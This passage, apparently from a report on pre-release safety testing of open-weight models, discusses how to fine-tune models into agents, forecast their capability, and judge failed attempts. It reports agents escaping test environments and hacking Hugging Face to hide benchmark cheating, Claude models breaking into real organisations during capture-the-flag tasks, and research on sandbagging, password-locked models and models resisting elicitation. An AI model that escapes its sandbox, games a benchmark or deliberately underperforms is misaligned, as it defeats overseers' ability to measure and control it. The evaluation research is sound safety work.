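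A model with no agent training would probably need a different mix of methods. Imitation did not improve gpt-oss but produced most of the gain for Qwen3 4B. If a model completes two tasks in a hundred, evaluators would have to start by training it on transcripts, first to teach the format of commands and then habits such as checking whether a command worked.

Evaluators would also need a wide range of training tasks. Normann and colleagues' final model succeeded in every attempt at the ten scenarios that resembled its training, but in only two out of ten attempts at a type of weakness left out of that training. It usually recognised the weakness but failed to complete the task. Gemma 4 31B, a larger open-weight model, succeeded in all ten attempts at the same scenario without any special training, so the researchers suspect that the smaller model lacked knowledge that Gemma had gained in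 pre-training. A single scenario is not much evidence, but it shows how evaluators could miss a capable specialist by testing it on a different kind of task from the one it was trained on, or mistake a specialist for a general agent by testing it only on the same kind.

Measuring a model's performance before fine-tuning would also be harder. Before the two stages of training, Qwen3 4B's success rate varied from 21.7% to 42.1% depending on how much detail the researchers put in the prompt. Afterward, it varied only from 88.3% to 91.7%. A developer that used the shortest prompt would have overstated the fine-tuning gap by about 20 percentage points.

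One practical approach is to train the model in two stages and report its score after each. The first stage would use general agent tasks, such as software repair and office work, for which training data is plentiful. The second would add data on the dangerous subject. If most of the gain came in the first stage, attackers could get most of it from ordinary commercial fine-tuning, without collecting dangerous data.

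### Cost

Such a test would be expensive enough that developers could object, but a large company can afford it. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, which would cost about $9.5 million at $4.50 an hour. The low end of the budget OpenAI assumed for an attacker, $1 million, is about a tenth of that. Evaluators can also reuse the practice environments, so much of the work carries over to the next release.

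A useful test can cost far less than $1 million, which a university group or start-up may not have. Normann and colleagues estimate that the computing for their final model cost $121. That figure excludes the search for a good method, in which they trained on six kinds of transcript and tried four ways of scoring attempts. Evaluators usually have to pay for such a search, while an attacker can copy the best published method. A small developer could still afford to test what an attacker might do with a few hundred dollars, but it could not claim to have ruled out more expensive attacks.

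The shortage of skilled staff may be harder to solve. Few small developers have people who know how to run reinforcement learning on agents. They could hire outside evaluators or share practice environments with other developers.

### The danger of building the model

Evaluators who succeed will have built the kind of agent they were worried about. Someone could steal the fine-tuned weights, or the agent could cause harm during the test. The Claude models that broke into real organisations did so during capture-the-flag tasks, and their prompt described a simulation without internet access. In another case in 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test escaped their test environment and hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face, according to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*.

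These incidents are a good reason to run the tests on isolated machines and check that the isolation works. They are a weak argument against testing, because once the weights are public, other people can do the same training with fewer precautions. If the test goes badly and the developer cancels the release, the danger stays within that company, which can delete the fine-tuned version or guard it like any closed model. OpenAI did not release its fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss.

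Evaluators can reduce the danger further by using harmless tasks. If a model learns to repair software over fifty steps, evaluators have shown that it can become an agent without teaching it to attack anything. This works less well when the concern is a particular kind of attack, because skill at repairing software only roughly predicts skill at breaking into it.

### Publishing a recipe

Attackers could also learn how to do the training from a published test. Wallace and colleagues therefore described their methods only in general terms, and judged that the benefits of openness outweighed the remaining risk. As a result, other researchers cannot repeat the experiment or check whether a better method would have changed the result. OpenAI partly made up for this by showing its reviewers unpublished details of the training data and methods.

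Developers have more reason to keep fine-tuning methods secret for dangerous biology than for agency. Several groups have already published complete methods and training data for turning open-weight models into agents, because people want agents for ordinary work. Normann and colleagues released their code, data and trained models, even though their agent's only skill is taking over computers. A developer would therefore hinder attackers very little by keeping secret its own method for training software agents. It can also publish the scores, budget and kinds of tasks without the training data, which would be enough for readers to see how hard it tried.

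## Forecasting later agent performance from small training runs

An attacker with $1 million could buy 222,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single chip) to train a model, while evaluators may have only 1,000. A large company could afford 222,000 hours but may not want to delay a release for months. In either case, evaluators can train the model on a small budget, measure how quickly it improves, and extrapolate to a larger budget.

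How much to trust a forecast depends on how far it extrapolates. Researchers have checked several kinds of forecast against longer training runs, but mostly for 2- to 16-fold increases in computing power. Going from 1,000 hours to 222,000 is a 222-fold increase.

### Predicting when an ability will appear

A model released as a non-agent may score close to zero on agent tasks both before and after a small training run, which leaves no trend to extrapolate. Language models have often scored no better than chance on a test until they reached a certain level of general capability, then started to improve. In 2024 this made it hard to predict what the next generation of models could do.

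Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning on a task moves this starting point towards weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data moves it further. They measured a model's general strength by its pre-training loss L, which is lower for models that predict text better. They then fitted the formula

score = a · max(E(D) − L, 0) + b,

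where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, E(D) is the loss at which the ability starts to appear, and b is the score from guessing. The starting point followed

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + c.

The researchers fitted the constants to models trained on different amounts of data. They then reduced D, the amount of training data, to the handful of examples that would go in a prompt, to forecast how strong a model would have to be to do the task without fine-tuning.

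They tested the method by fitting it to saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, OpenLLaMA, and checking the forecasts on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. The forecasts worked up to 4.3 times ahead in pre-training compute on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and 3.9 times ahead on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). On CoLA (grammar) and CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning), the forecasts worked only 2.3 and 1.9 times ahead. The method was also somewhat erratic. On GSM8K, one forecast just missed the target, although another based on weaker models had hit it.

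Snell and colleagues then tried APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of problems. They forecast that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no larger Llama 2 model to check this with.

These forecasts are about larger models, but evaluators of an open-weight model want to know what more fine-tuning would do to the same model. They could fix L at the shipped model's loss and use the formula to estimate how much data would raise E(D) above L, which is when the ability should start to appear. Suppose fine-tuning on 500 transcripts produces the ability only in models with a loss below 1.9, while 5,000 transcripts are enough for models with a loss below 2.1. A model with a loss of 2.0 should then need between 500 and 5,000 transcripts.

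Evaluators would need copies of the model from different stages of pre-training to fit the formula, which the developer has but outsiders usually don't. The formula would also predict only when the score is expected to rise above zero, not how high it would go. Snell and colleagues doubted that the method would work as well for agents, which have to combine many skills, and nobody appears to have tested this use of it. Snell and colleagues also point out that OpenAI had made forecasts 1,000 times ahead for abilities that smaller models already showed. It is therefore worth training a model until it succeeds at some tasks before forecasting the rest.

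### Extending the curve of a training run

Once a model succeeds some of the time, evaluators can plot its score against the computing power spent on training and continue the curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study such curves. They describe the score R after an amount of compute C as

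R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

Here R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply the score rises. When compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale, the score follows an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off.

In the largest experiment, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They fitted the S-curve to scores from the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the unstable early part, and then continued training to 100,000. The later scores stayed close to the curve, which had a ceiling of 64.5%. A power law, which researchers usually fit to pre-training, did much worse. Fitted to the same scores, it predicted a ceiling of 100%. When the researchers left out scores from before 5,000 GPU-hours,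 the power law's predicted ceiling fell to 74%, while the S-curve's stayed the same.

Forecasting was easier in this experiment than evaluators could expect in a release test. Khatri and colleagues had about 75 scores to fit, their test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, and they forecast performance at only twice the compute used for the fit. Some of the other training methods they tried broke down after a few thousand GPU-hours, so a curve fitted to the early part of such a run would have been too optimistic.

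### Two curves through the same three scores

Suppose evaluators train a non-agentic model by reinforcement learning. It completes 12% of a set of agent tasks after 100 GPU-hours, about 19% after 300 and 27% after 1,000. The evaluators want to forecast its score after 100,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $450,000 at $4.50 per GPU-hour.

If the score started at zero, S-curves with ceilings of 40% and 70% both fit these results. So does a straight line that adds 15 points for every tenfold increase in compute.

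| GPU-hours | S-curve with a 40% ceiling | S-curve with a 70% ceiling | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 300 | 19.1% | 18.2% | 19.2% |
| 1,000 | 27.0% | 27.0% | 27.0% |
| 3,000 | 32.6% | 36.1% | 34.2% |
| 10,000 | 36.4% | 45.9% | 42.0% |
| 100,000 | 39.2% | 59.7% | 57.0% |

At 300 hours, the two S-curves are less than one percentage point apart. With 500 tasks and one attempt at each, a score of 19% would have a margin of error of about 3.4 points either way. The evaluators would need roughly 8,000 independent attempts to tell the curves apart at 300 hours, even if the other two scores were exact.

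The true value could also lie outside this range. An S-curve with a ceiling of 100% passes through 18.0% at 300 hours and reaches 73% at 100,000 hours. Each curve has three adjustable numbers (the ceiling, the midpoint and the steepness), so a close fit to three scores is hardly evidence for any of the curves.

Training for longer is the most reliable way to narrow the range. At 3,000 hours, the S-curves are still too close to separate with 500 tasks. At 10,000 hours, they are more than nine points apart, and one test would probably be enough to tell them apart. Training that long would cost about $45,000, a tenth of the cost of the full run.

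Testing more often and on more tasks also helps. Khatri and colleagues measured the score every 100 training steps on 1,000 problems, with 16 attempts at each. They also repeated one run three times to see how much the results varied by chance, and the estimated ceiling moved by no more than 1.5 points either way.

Results from similar models can rule out some of the curves. In the example, the steepness B is about 0.69 for the 40% ceiling and 0.48 for the 70% ceiling, so evaluators who knew the usual steepness for their method would have a reason to prefer one curve. If someone had already turned the same weights into an agent that scored 50% on these tasks, a forecast of 39% would underestimate what an attacker could achieve, even if it were right for the evaluators' own method.

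### Curves for agents

Khatri and colleagues studied mathematics and some programming, and left agents to future work. Later studies found that the curve's shape can change with the training data. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base twice, once on mathematics alone and once with programming problems added. They fitted an S-curve and a straight line to the first 200 training steps of each run, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

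Over the first 200 steps, the straight line and the S-curve were often almost impossible to tell apart. Afterwards, the mathematics run followed the straight line more closely, while the mixed run levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were good for mathematics and less reliable for programming and planning. This is discouraging for tests of agency, because evaluators usually want to forecast performance on tasks unlike those in training.

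The paper also shows mathematically that, under simplifying assumptions, both shapes are good approximations over a limited range of training. A good fit within that range therefore doesn't show which shape will hold beyond it.

In some agent training, the score has not levelled off. *daVinci-Env* (2026) reports results for models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, each trained to repair software in two scaffolds. In all four cases, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training steps. Evaluators could use this trend to forecast a slightly longer run, but not to estimate where the score would level off.

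Compute may also be the wrong quantity to forecast from. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-8B twice with the same amount of compute and generated text. The two versions ended 14 percentage points apart because the researchers divided the training differently between new environments, new tasks and repeated attempts. An environment here is the setting in which an agent works, including its tools and how they respond.

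He and colleagues measured failure as the negative logarithm of the success rate. For the part of this that training could remove, they fitted

K · D^(−α),

where D is the number of environments, tasks or attempts. With Qwen3-8B on mathematics and programming, α was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts. Doubling the number of environments therefore removed about 25% of the remaining avoidable failure, compared with 16% for tasks and 7% for attempts. The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, training algorithm and type of task they tried, though they do not claim that the exact values will hold elsewhere.

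Adding tasks also barely improved performance when there were few environments. Evaluators who train a model in only a few environments could therefore mistake a plateau in its score for the model's limit, when an attacker with more varied training material could raise the score well beyond it.

The most successful long-range forecast for agents takes this variety into account. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Apple generated 64 artificial apps and hundreds of thousands of tasks that required using them. They fine-tuned 849 models on different selections of transcripts from a stronger model. They then fitted a formula to the lower-compute runs and used it to predict the results of the highest-compute quarter, some of which took 16 times as much compute as any run in the fit.

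The average error was 0.0285 on a combined, normalised score from several benchmarks. A formula that used only the number of tasks had an error of 0.1706, about six times as large. The benchmarks used different apps from the training data, so this is a better test for evaluators' purposes than forecasting performance on familiar problems. But Szot and colleagues used imitation learning, not reinforcement learning, and few evaluators could train hundreds of models for one release. It would be more practical for one group to fit such a formula and for others to check it on a new model with a few training runs.

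### Extrapolating from repeated attempts

Evaluators can also forecast performance without further training by giving the model a few attempts at each task and estimating how it would do with many more. Wallace and colleagues used this method to estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional security challenges.

The ordinary formula for pass@k would be too optimistic here, because a model often repeats its mistakes and some challenges are much harder than others. Wallace and colleagues allowed for this with a second constant, α:

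pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α).

When α is 1, this is the ordinary formula. When α is 0.5, 100 attempts count as only 10 independent ones. If a single attempt solves 10% of the challenges, the model needs 14 attempts to reach 75% when α is 1 and about 350 when α is 0.44.

This method is weak because its formula always approaches 100%, whatever the values of p and α. If 30% of the challenges were beyond gpt-oss, it would never reach 75%, yet its scores over the first few attempts might look much the same. Wallace and colleagues call the estimate naive. It shows that gpt-oss was far from 75%, but it is too rough to distinguish 367 attempts from, say, 200 or 1,000.

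They thought a well-funded group could make hundreds of attempts when searching open-source code for vulnerabilities, but that needing so many attempts would probably deter anyone trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

An attacker can also combine repeated attempts with training, which may change the whole curve of success rate against number of attempts. Cheng and colleagues' mathematics training raised Qwen3-14B's success rate on a reasoning task called BoxNet from 3.8% to 9.9% in one attempt, and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. More often, training lowered the success rate within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics, where it usually still raised the rate for a single attempt. A forecast from the shipped model's repeated attempts could be too low or too high for a fine-tuned version, so evaluators should plot the curve for both.

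### Forecasting from general benchmarks

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted the scores of future agents from the general progress of language models. They fitted a straight line, by release date, to leading models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They then used an S-curve to convert a rating into a score on an agent benchmark.

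They compared six methods by using older results to predict later models' scores on general benchmarks. This method, which uses Chatbot Arena ratings, came second, with a typical error of 9.5 percentage points. The best method had an error of 8.2 points but needed each model's results on several benchmarks, whereas almost every leading model had a Chatbot Arena rating.

Early in 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* predicted that in January 2026 the best model would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold and 87% with the most effective scaffold available. The 87% forecast was fairly good. According to There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*, a list of published scores, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80.9% in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 87.6% in April 2026, about three months later than predicted.

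The forecast for simple scaffolds was much too low. Pimpale and colleagues had expected a simple scaffold to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2028. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* lists a February 2026 score of 77.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold that gives the model only a command line, according to SWE-bench. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.0% in the same scaffold, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Scores therefore passed 90% at least 16 months early, although memorised solutions may account for some of the rise.

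The most likely explanation is that developers had trained the newer models to act as agents. In Pimpale and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in a simple scaffold, while it reached 62.2% in the best published one. A year later, Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 77.8% and 79% in all three scaffolds that Wizwand lists. A model with enough training as an agent seems to need much less help from its scaffold. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their data came almost entirely from models whose progress depended on pre-training, and that newer kinds of training could make their forecasts too low.

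A developer could make the same mistake by forecasting a non-agentic model's future from its performance before agent training. But the curve that predicts agent scores from ratings could help reveal a fine-tuning gap. If a model's answers are rated about as highly as those of capable agents, yet it does far worse on agent tasks, it probably lacks agent training more than general ability. Those agents' scores then give a rough idea of what fine-tuning could achieve. Evaluators would have to refit the curve regularly, since one based on models from early 2025 would now predict scores that are much too low.

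### Changes that the curves leave out

A training curve applies to one model, trained by one method on one set of data. A better method can raise the ceiling. In one of Khatri and colleagues' experiments, using more precise numbers in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Even an accurate forecast of the old method's ceiling would have been nine points too low for what the model could reach with the change.

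The best method can change as the budget grows, so it is safer to extend the curves of two or three methods and use the highest forecast. For example, Khatri and colleagues found that training on larger batches of problems looked worse at first than training on small batches, but later overtook it.

New training environments can make a larger difference. Szot and colleagues' agents scored an average of 30.5 percentage points higher across three benchmarks than agents trained on a large dataset NVIDIA released in 2025. A curve fitted to training on the older dataset could not have predicted that gain.

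Scaffolds keep changing too, and the same weights can score very differently in different scaffolds. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports results on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test of software repair, where GPT-5.4-nano scored 37.4% in a scaffold with only a command line and 52.1% in OpenAI's Codex. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after Epoch upgraded its scaffold and test environments and changed its limits on how much text a model could use.

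Evaluators can use older open-weight models to get a rough idea of how much to allow for later improvements. With Qwen3-32B, for example, even a perfect forecast of DeepSWE's result would have been 17 points below what Together AI later got from the same weights. For a dozen older models, evaluators could measure the gap between what the methods known at release could achieve and the best result since, then add a typical gap to their own forecast. This allowance would be imprecise, because scaffolds changed over the same period and future progress may be faster, but without it evaluators would be assuming that training methods stop improving on the day of release.

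## What a failed attempt to train an agent shows

If evaluators fine-tune a model that completed 2 of 100 agent tasks, and the new version completes 55 without cheating, they have proved that someone can build an agent of that quality from the weights. If the new version still completes only 2, they have shown only that this attempt did not work, since another team with better training data might have reached 55.

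A successful attempt raises the lower bound on R(M, B) from 2 to 55, but a failed one leaves it at 2, its value before training. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), there is no clear point at which evaluators have tried hard enough. OpenAI's training barely improved gpt-oss at security tasks, and the cause may have been the training as much as the model.

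A failed attempt to train an agent can be useful evidence that the model can't become one. The evidence is stronger if the same attempt would probably have worked on a model that could. Evaluators therefore have to rule out ordinary faults in the training, then find out how often their method works on models that can become agents.

### A failed run and a smaller model that succeeded

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes six reinforcement learning runs meant to teach a 14-billion-parameter model to repair software. The model practised on about 280 real bugs. In the first run it earned a reward only if the project's tests passed, and within 30 training steps its outputs had shrunk to about four tokens. Verma spent the next five runs making the training stable. The last run reached step 146 without collapsing, but only about 5% of the model's attempts passed any test, and it had not learned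 to fix any new bugs.

Verma's chapter on this result is titled "Why a 14B Can't Solve Full-Repo Bugs", but the text limits the claim to this reward, this software setup and these 280 bugs. Those limits matter because *SWE-Lego* (2026) used supervised fine-tuning alone to train Qwen3-8B, a model little more than half the size, to fix 42.2% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The two projects used different models, data and tests, so this is not a fair comparison of training methods, but it does show that Verma's model did not fail simply because it was too small.

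### Attempts that never finish

A turn limit can make a capable agent look incapable. Garg's team found an example in CTI-REALM, a test in which an agent reads a report on a hacking campaign, searches stored logs for traces of the attack, and writes a rule to detect it. The published version of the test allows 70 messages per task. An agent that reaches the limit never submits its work, so it scores zero on all five stages, including any it had completed.

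Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026) ran 26 models on 50 of these tasks in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*. DeepSeek-v4-flash hit the 70-message limit on 12 tasks. With a higher limit it finished every task, and its average score rose from 0.51 to 0.62. The higher limit also changed which model came first, although the leading models' scores were too close to rank them with confidence.

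One unfinished attempt does not show that a task needs a higher message limit. GLM-5.3-flash ran out of messages on two tasks with a limit of 250, but when the researchers reran them with a limit of 500, it finished in 91 and 60 messages. A higher limit also does not help every model, since gpt-oss-120b scored only 0.34 with ample messages to finish. Other settings can matter as much as the limit. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.52 with its reasoning mode on and 0.39 with it off, and off is the default.

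A limit is more harmful during training, because the algorithm then gives a nearly finished attempt the same score as a hopeless one. Verma's first version of a simple number puzzle allowed 256 tokens per answer, which cut off every attempt. With 1,024 tokens, only about 3% of attempts were cut off, and the model learned to solve nearly all the puzzles. In a separate project, Verma raised a search agent's limit to four turns and gained about 15 percentage points on questions that need several searches. The model could already answer them, but the old limit had stopped it too soon.

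Bugs in the scoring program can have a similar effect. Verma once tested a trained model on school mathematics with a limit of 512 tokens. The model often used them all on reasoning before it reached its answer. The program then took a number from the middle of the reasoning and marked it wrong, which made the model look broken. After Verma fixed both problems, the trained model scored 90.5% and the original 89.5%, so the training had made almost no difference.

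Evaluators can also stop training too early. Verma ended one mathematics run at about step 50 because the model's outputs were becoming less varied, which is often a sign of collapse. When Verma resumed the run, the model's score on problems outside the training set rose from 59% to 65%.

### Rewards too rare to learn from

A model released as a non-agent may also succeed too rarely for reinforcement learning to work. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, gives each attempt i in a group of attempts at the same task a weight

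A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ,

where r_i is the attempt's reward, r̄ is the group's average reward, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards (plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero). Training reinforces attempts with positive weights and discourages those with negative ones.

If one of 16 attempts succeeds and receives a reward of 1, its weight is about 3.9 and each failure's weight is about −0.26. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so every weight is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves that, with pass-or-fail rewards, only groups containing both successes and failures give the algorithm any information about the task.

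At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance that all 16 attempts fail is 0.999^16, or about 98%, so the model would learn from only about 16 of every 1,000 groups. That number rises to about 149 at a success rate of 1% and about 815 at 10%. If the successes all come from a few easy tasks, even fewer groups will be useful.

Most of a training run is often wasted in this way. In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026), 74% of groups gave no learning signal on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. Verma trained a 32-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics, and about 70% of the steps had a reward of exactly zero. Verma prepared to stop the run because it seemed to be failing, but then noticed that the average reward in the remaining steps was a healthy 0.48.

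Partial credit can fix the problem. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) describes a question-answering model that was first rewarded only for exact matches, and its task reward stayed at zero for several hundred steps. With credit for partly correct answers, the average reward was 0.23 at step 5.

Partial credit has to measure progress towards the real goal. In some of the software runs, Verma gave points for things like running commands and producing longer output. This gave the algorithm something to reinforce and helped keep the training stable, but the model learned to do these things without repairing more bugs.

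### Four methods that failed on the same data

Trying several training algorithms may not help if they all have the same problem. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a route-finding puzzle. Ten paths of ten points each lead out from a centre, and the model has to list the points on the path to a given destination. Before training, the model never produced a correct answer.

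The researchers tried four reinforcement learning methods, three of which might have helped with rare rewards. One of these three encouraged the model to vary its answers, and the other two tried to reward useful intermediate steps. All four scored zero, even though the researchers ran two of the slower ones about five times as long as the others. Rewarding intermediate steps did not help because the program rated each step by whether it made eventual success more likely, and no attempt succeeded. When the researchers had stronger models rate the steps, the trained model received a signal but still did not learn the task.

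They then went back to the simplest method and made half the training puzzles easier, with five paths of five points. The model trained on this mix learned to solve about 85% of the hard puzzles. A version trained only on the easier puzzles solved about 65% of the hard ones.

The easier puzzles had to be hard enough to teach the model something useful. When they had only two paths, the model learned to check two paths and then answer, which rarely works on a puzzle with ten paths. Adding puzzles whose paths had only two points did not help either. Mixing puzzles of all difficulty levels worked, so evaluators would not have needed to know the right level in advance.

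The experiment tested only one small model on an artificial puzzle, and Prakash and Buvanesh do not claim that the result carries over to programming. They also deliberately left out supervised fine-tuning, which evaluators would normally try first. Still, evaluators who stopped after the four methods would have reported four failures, all with the same cause. For an agent that fails at 50-step tasks, the equivalent of the easier puzzles would be tasks that take 3, 10 and 25 steps.

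### When fine-tuning should remove underperformance

Some models have an ability but do not use it in tests, perhaps because developers trained them to refuse or because they are deliberately doing badly. Clymer argues that fine-tuning will reveal the ability if three conditions hold:

1. If the model underperforms on the test tasks, it also does so on the training tasks.
2. Training penalises underperformance, so the model scores better when it does its best.
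3. The penalty is enough to remove the underperformance.

When evaluators have only a few tasks, the ones they train on may not represent the ones they test on. Clymer imagines evaluators who collect ten dangerous tasks, train the model on five and test it on the other five. In one of the test tasks, the model has to collude with another AI system. If the model deliberately underperforms only on that task, training it on the first five may not correct the problem.

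The penalty can fail if human graders cannot tell good work from the model's best work. It can also fail if the model learns by imitating people, because people's approach to a task may not suit the model. Clymer notes that AI agents in one test of research engineering checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. An agent trained to copy the experts might lose a habit that helps it.

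Clymer expects training to remove deliberate underperformance about as easily as it removes refusals. But evaluators may have the budget for only a handful of good examples. And if the model underperforms on only a few of many training tasks, correcting this will barely improve its training score, so training may not remove the behaviour.

An assistant that refuses all multi-step tasks probably meets all three conditions when evaluators train it on examples of the work it refuses. The conditions do not cover a model that never learned to act, because such a model already performs as well as it can. If training fails on such a model, it may need more examples.

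### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested how well fine-tuning recovers abilities a model definitely has. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to do well at a task only if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the ability without using the password.

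The tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions. For the three tasks with long answers, one good example was often enough to recover most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because the model learns much less from a one-letter answer than from a page of code.

After enough examples, most scores came close to those with the password, except on explaining mistakes in code, where imitation levelled off well below the model's true ability. Models trained on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama-7B itself but often fell far short of what they could do with the password. Evaluators who train a model on a weaker model's answers could therefore underestimate it, however many examples they use.

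Training on one locked subject usually restored performance on the others, even when each had its own password. But training on a subject that the researchers had never locked did little to restore performance on the locked ones. Evaluators who fine-tune a model only on harmless tasks that it already does well could therefore miss a hidden ability in other tasks.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where nobody can write good examples but a program can check the answers. It recovered most of the ability to write code and explain mistakes. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer by chance. A model that had learned to output random tokens when locked did not improve at all. The researchers struggled to get PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to work, so they used simpler methods.

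In all of these experiments, the researchers added the lock to a model that already had the ability, and such a lock may be unusually easy to remove. So they also trained very small models from scratch with the lock in place. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many examples, which was still not many.

The study is good evidence that a few examples can bring back an ability that training has suppressed, but much weaker evidence about agency. All the tasks required a single answer, and the researchers were looking only for abilities that some prompt could have brought out, not ones a model would have to learn. They also warn that naturally hidden abilities may be harder to reach than the ones they locked on purpose.

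In a later exercise, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team built models that underperformed in certain tests and another team tried to identify them. When the second team could study only the models' outputs, it missed some of them and wrongly flagged many ordinary models. Training the models on the kind of tasks used in the test recovered the hidden abilities of every underperforming model. However, *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that models can be made to resist reinforcement learning meant to bring out their abilities.

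### Testing the method on models with known abilities

Before relying on a failed attempt, evaluators can try their method on a positive control, a model they know has a hidden ability. If the method doesn't bring out that ability, its failure on the new model is weak evidence about what the new model can do. Password-locked models are convenient controls because evaluators can enter the password and measure the hidden ability directly.

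A control that is too easy to unlock makes a method look better than it is, because even a careless method will pass if one example is enough to unlock the control. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that success on such a model reflects the model's weakness more than the method's strength.

The opposite mistake is to use a control that has lost the ability altogether. A method that finds nothing in such a control may still work. Finke and colleagues built control models that find security flaws in code but leave the harder ones out of their answers. They checked that the models still had the ability by looking for the missing flaws in the models' written reasoning, which the people trying to recover the ability could not see.

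Evaluators can use locked models to test whether a method uncovers an ability, but a model with no agent training may have to learn one. They could use older open-weight models as controls for this. For example, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B can be fine-tuned to reach about 40% on SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent. Evaluators could start from the same weights, use the method they plan to use on the new model, and see how close they get to 40%. If they reach only 10%, a failure on the new model is very weak evidence about what that model can learn. They should leave out the transcripts that produced the published result, or they will be testing those transcripts instead of their own.

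Such controls are expensive. Ten training runs the size of DeepSWE's would cost about $410,000. Most developers will probably run only a few, or use smaller models and accept that the results may not carry over to larger ones.

### How much a failure should change an estimate

The results from positive controls can be turned into a rough probability. Let p be the chance, before the test, that the model can become a competent agent within the assumed budget. Let d be the chance that the evaluators' method would succeed if so. If the method never produces a false success, then after one failure the chance that the model can still become an agent is

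p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

Suppose p is 50%, so that 100 out of 200 such models could become agents. A method with a d of 80% succeeds on 80 of those 100 and fails on the other 20. It also fails on the 100 models that cannot become agents. After a failure, the chance that the model could still become an agent is therefore 20 in 120, or about 17%. With a d of 40%, the method fails on 60 of the models that could become agents, and the chance is 60 in 160, or about 38%.

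Evaluators never know d exactly. If their method recovers the ability in nine of ten controls, the obvious estimate of d is 90%, which would leave a chance of about 9% that a model has the ability after a failed attempt. But with only ten controls, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to almost 100%. If d is 55%, that chance is about 31%. Even if the method never missed, evaluators would need about 35 controls for the interval's lower bound to reach 90%.

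The starting estimate can matter more than the quality of the method:

| Share of reachable abilities the method finds | Chance left if it was 10% before | If it was 50% | If it was 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 17% | 64% |
| 55% | 5% | 31% | 80% |
| 40% | 6% | 38% | 84% |

For a large, general-purpose language model, 90% may be a fairer starting estimate than 50%, because other groups have already turned many such models into agents. Agency would then still be more likely than not after a single failure by a good method. A low starting estimate would need a specific reason, such as a very small model or training data without programming or instructions.

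Repeated failures can make the chance that a model can be trained into an agent much lower still, but only if they have different causes. Starting from 50%, two independent failures would leave about 4% if each method works on 80% of trainable models. Prakash and Buvanesh's four methods were far from independent because they all needed the model to succeed at least occasionally. Evaluators learn more from a second attempt if they change the data as well as the algorithm, or give the job to a team that has not seen the first attempt.

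The calculation also assumes that the controls resemble the new model. A method that unlocks ten refusing assistants might have a much lower d on a base model that has never used a tool. Evaluators who are unsure of d can calculate the result for several values and publish every result.

### What a report of failure should contain

*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities, without details of how the evaluators tried to bring them out, is really only a claim about a test setup. This applies with particular force to failures, because readers cannot judge a failed attempt without knowing how good it was. A useful report would include:

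- the score, set before training began, that would have counted as success;
- the compute, staff time and training data they used, including the strength of any teacher model;
- every method they tried, including those they abandoned, and the best score from each;
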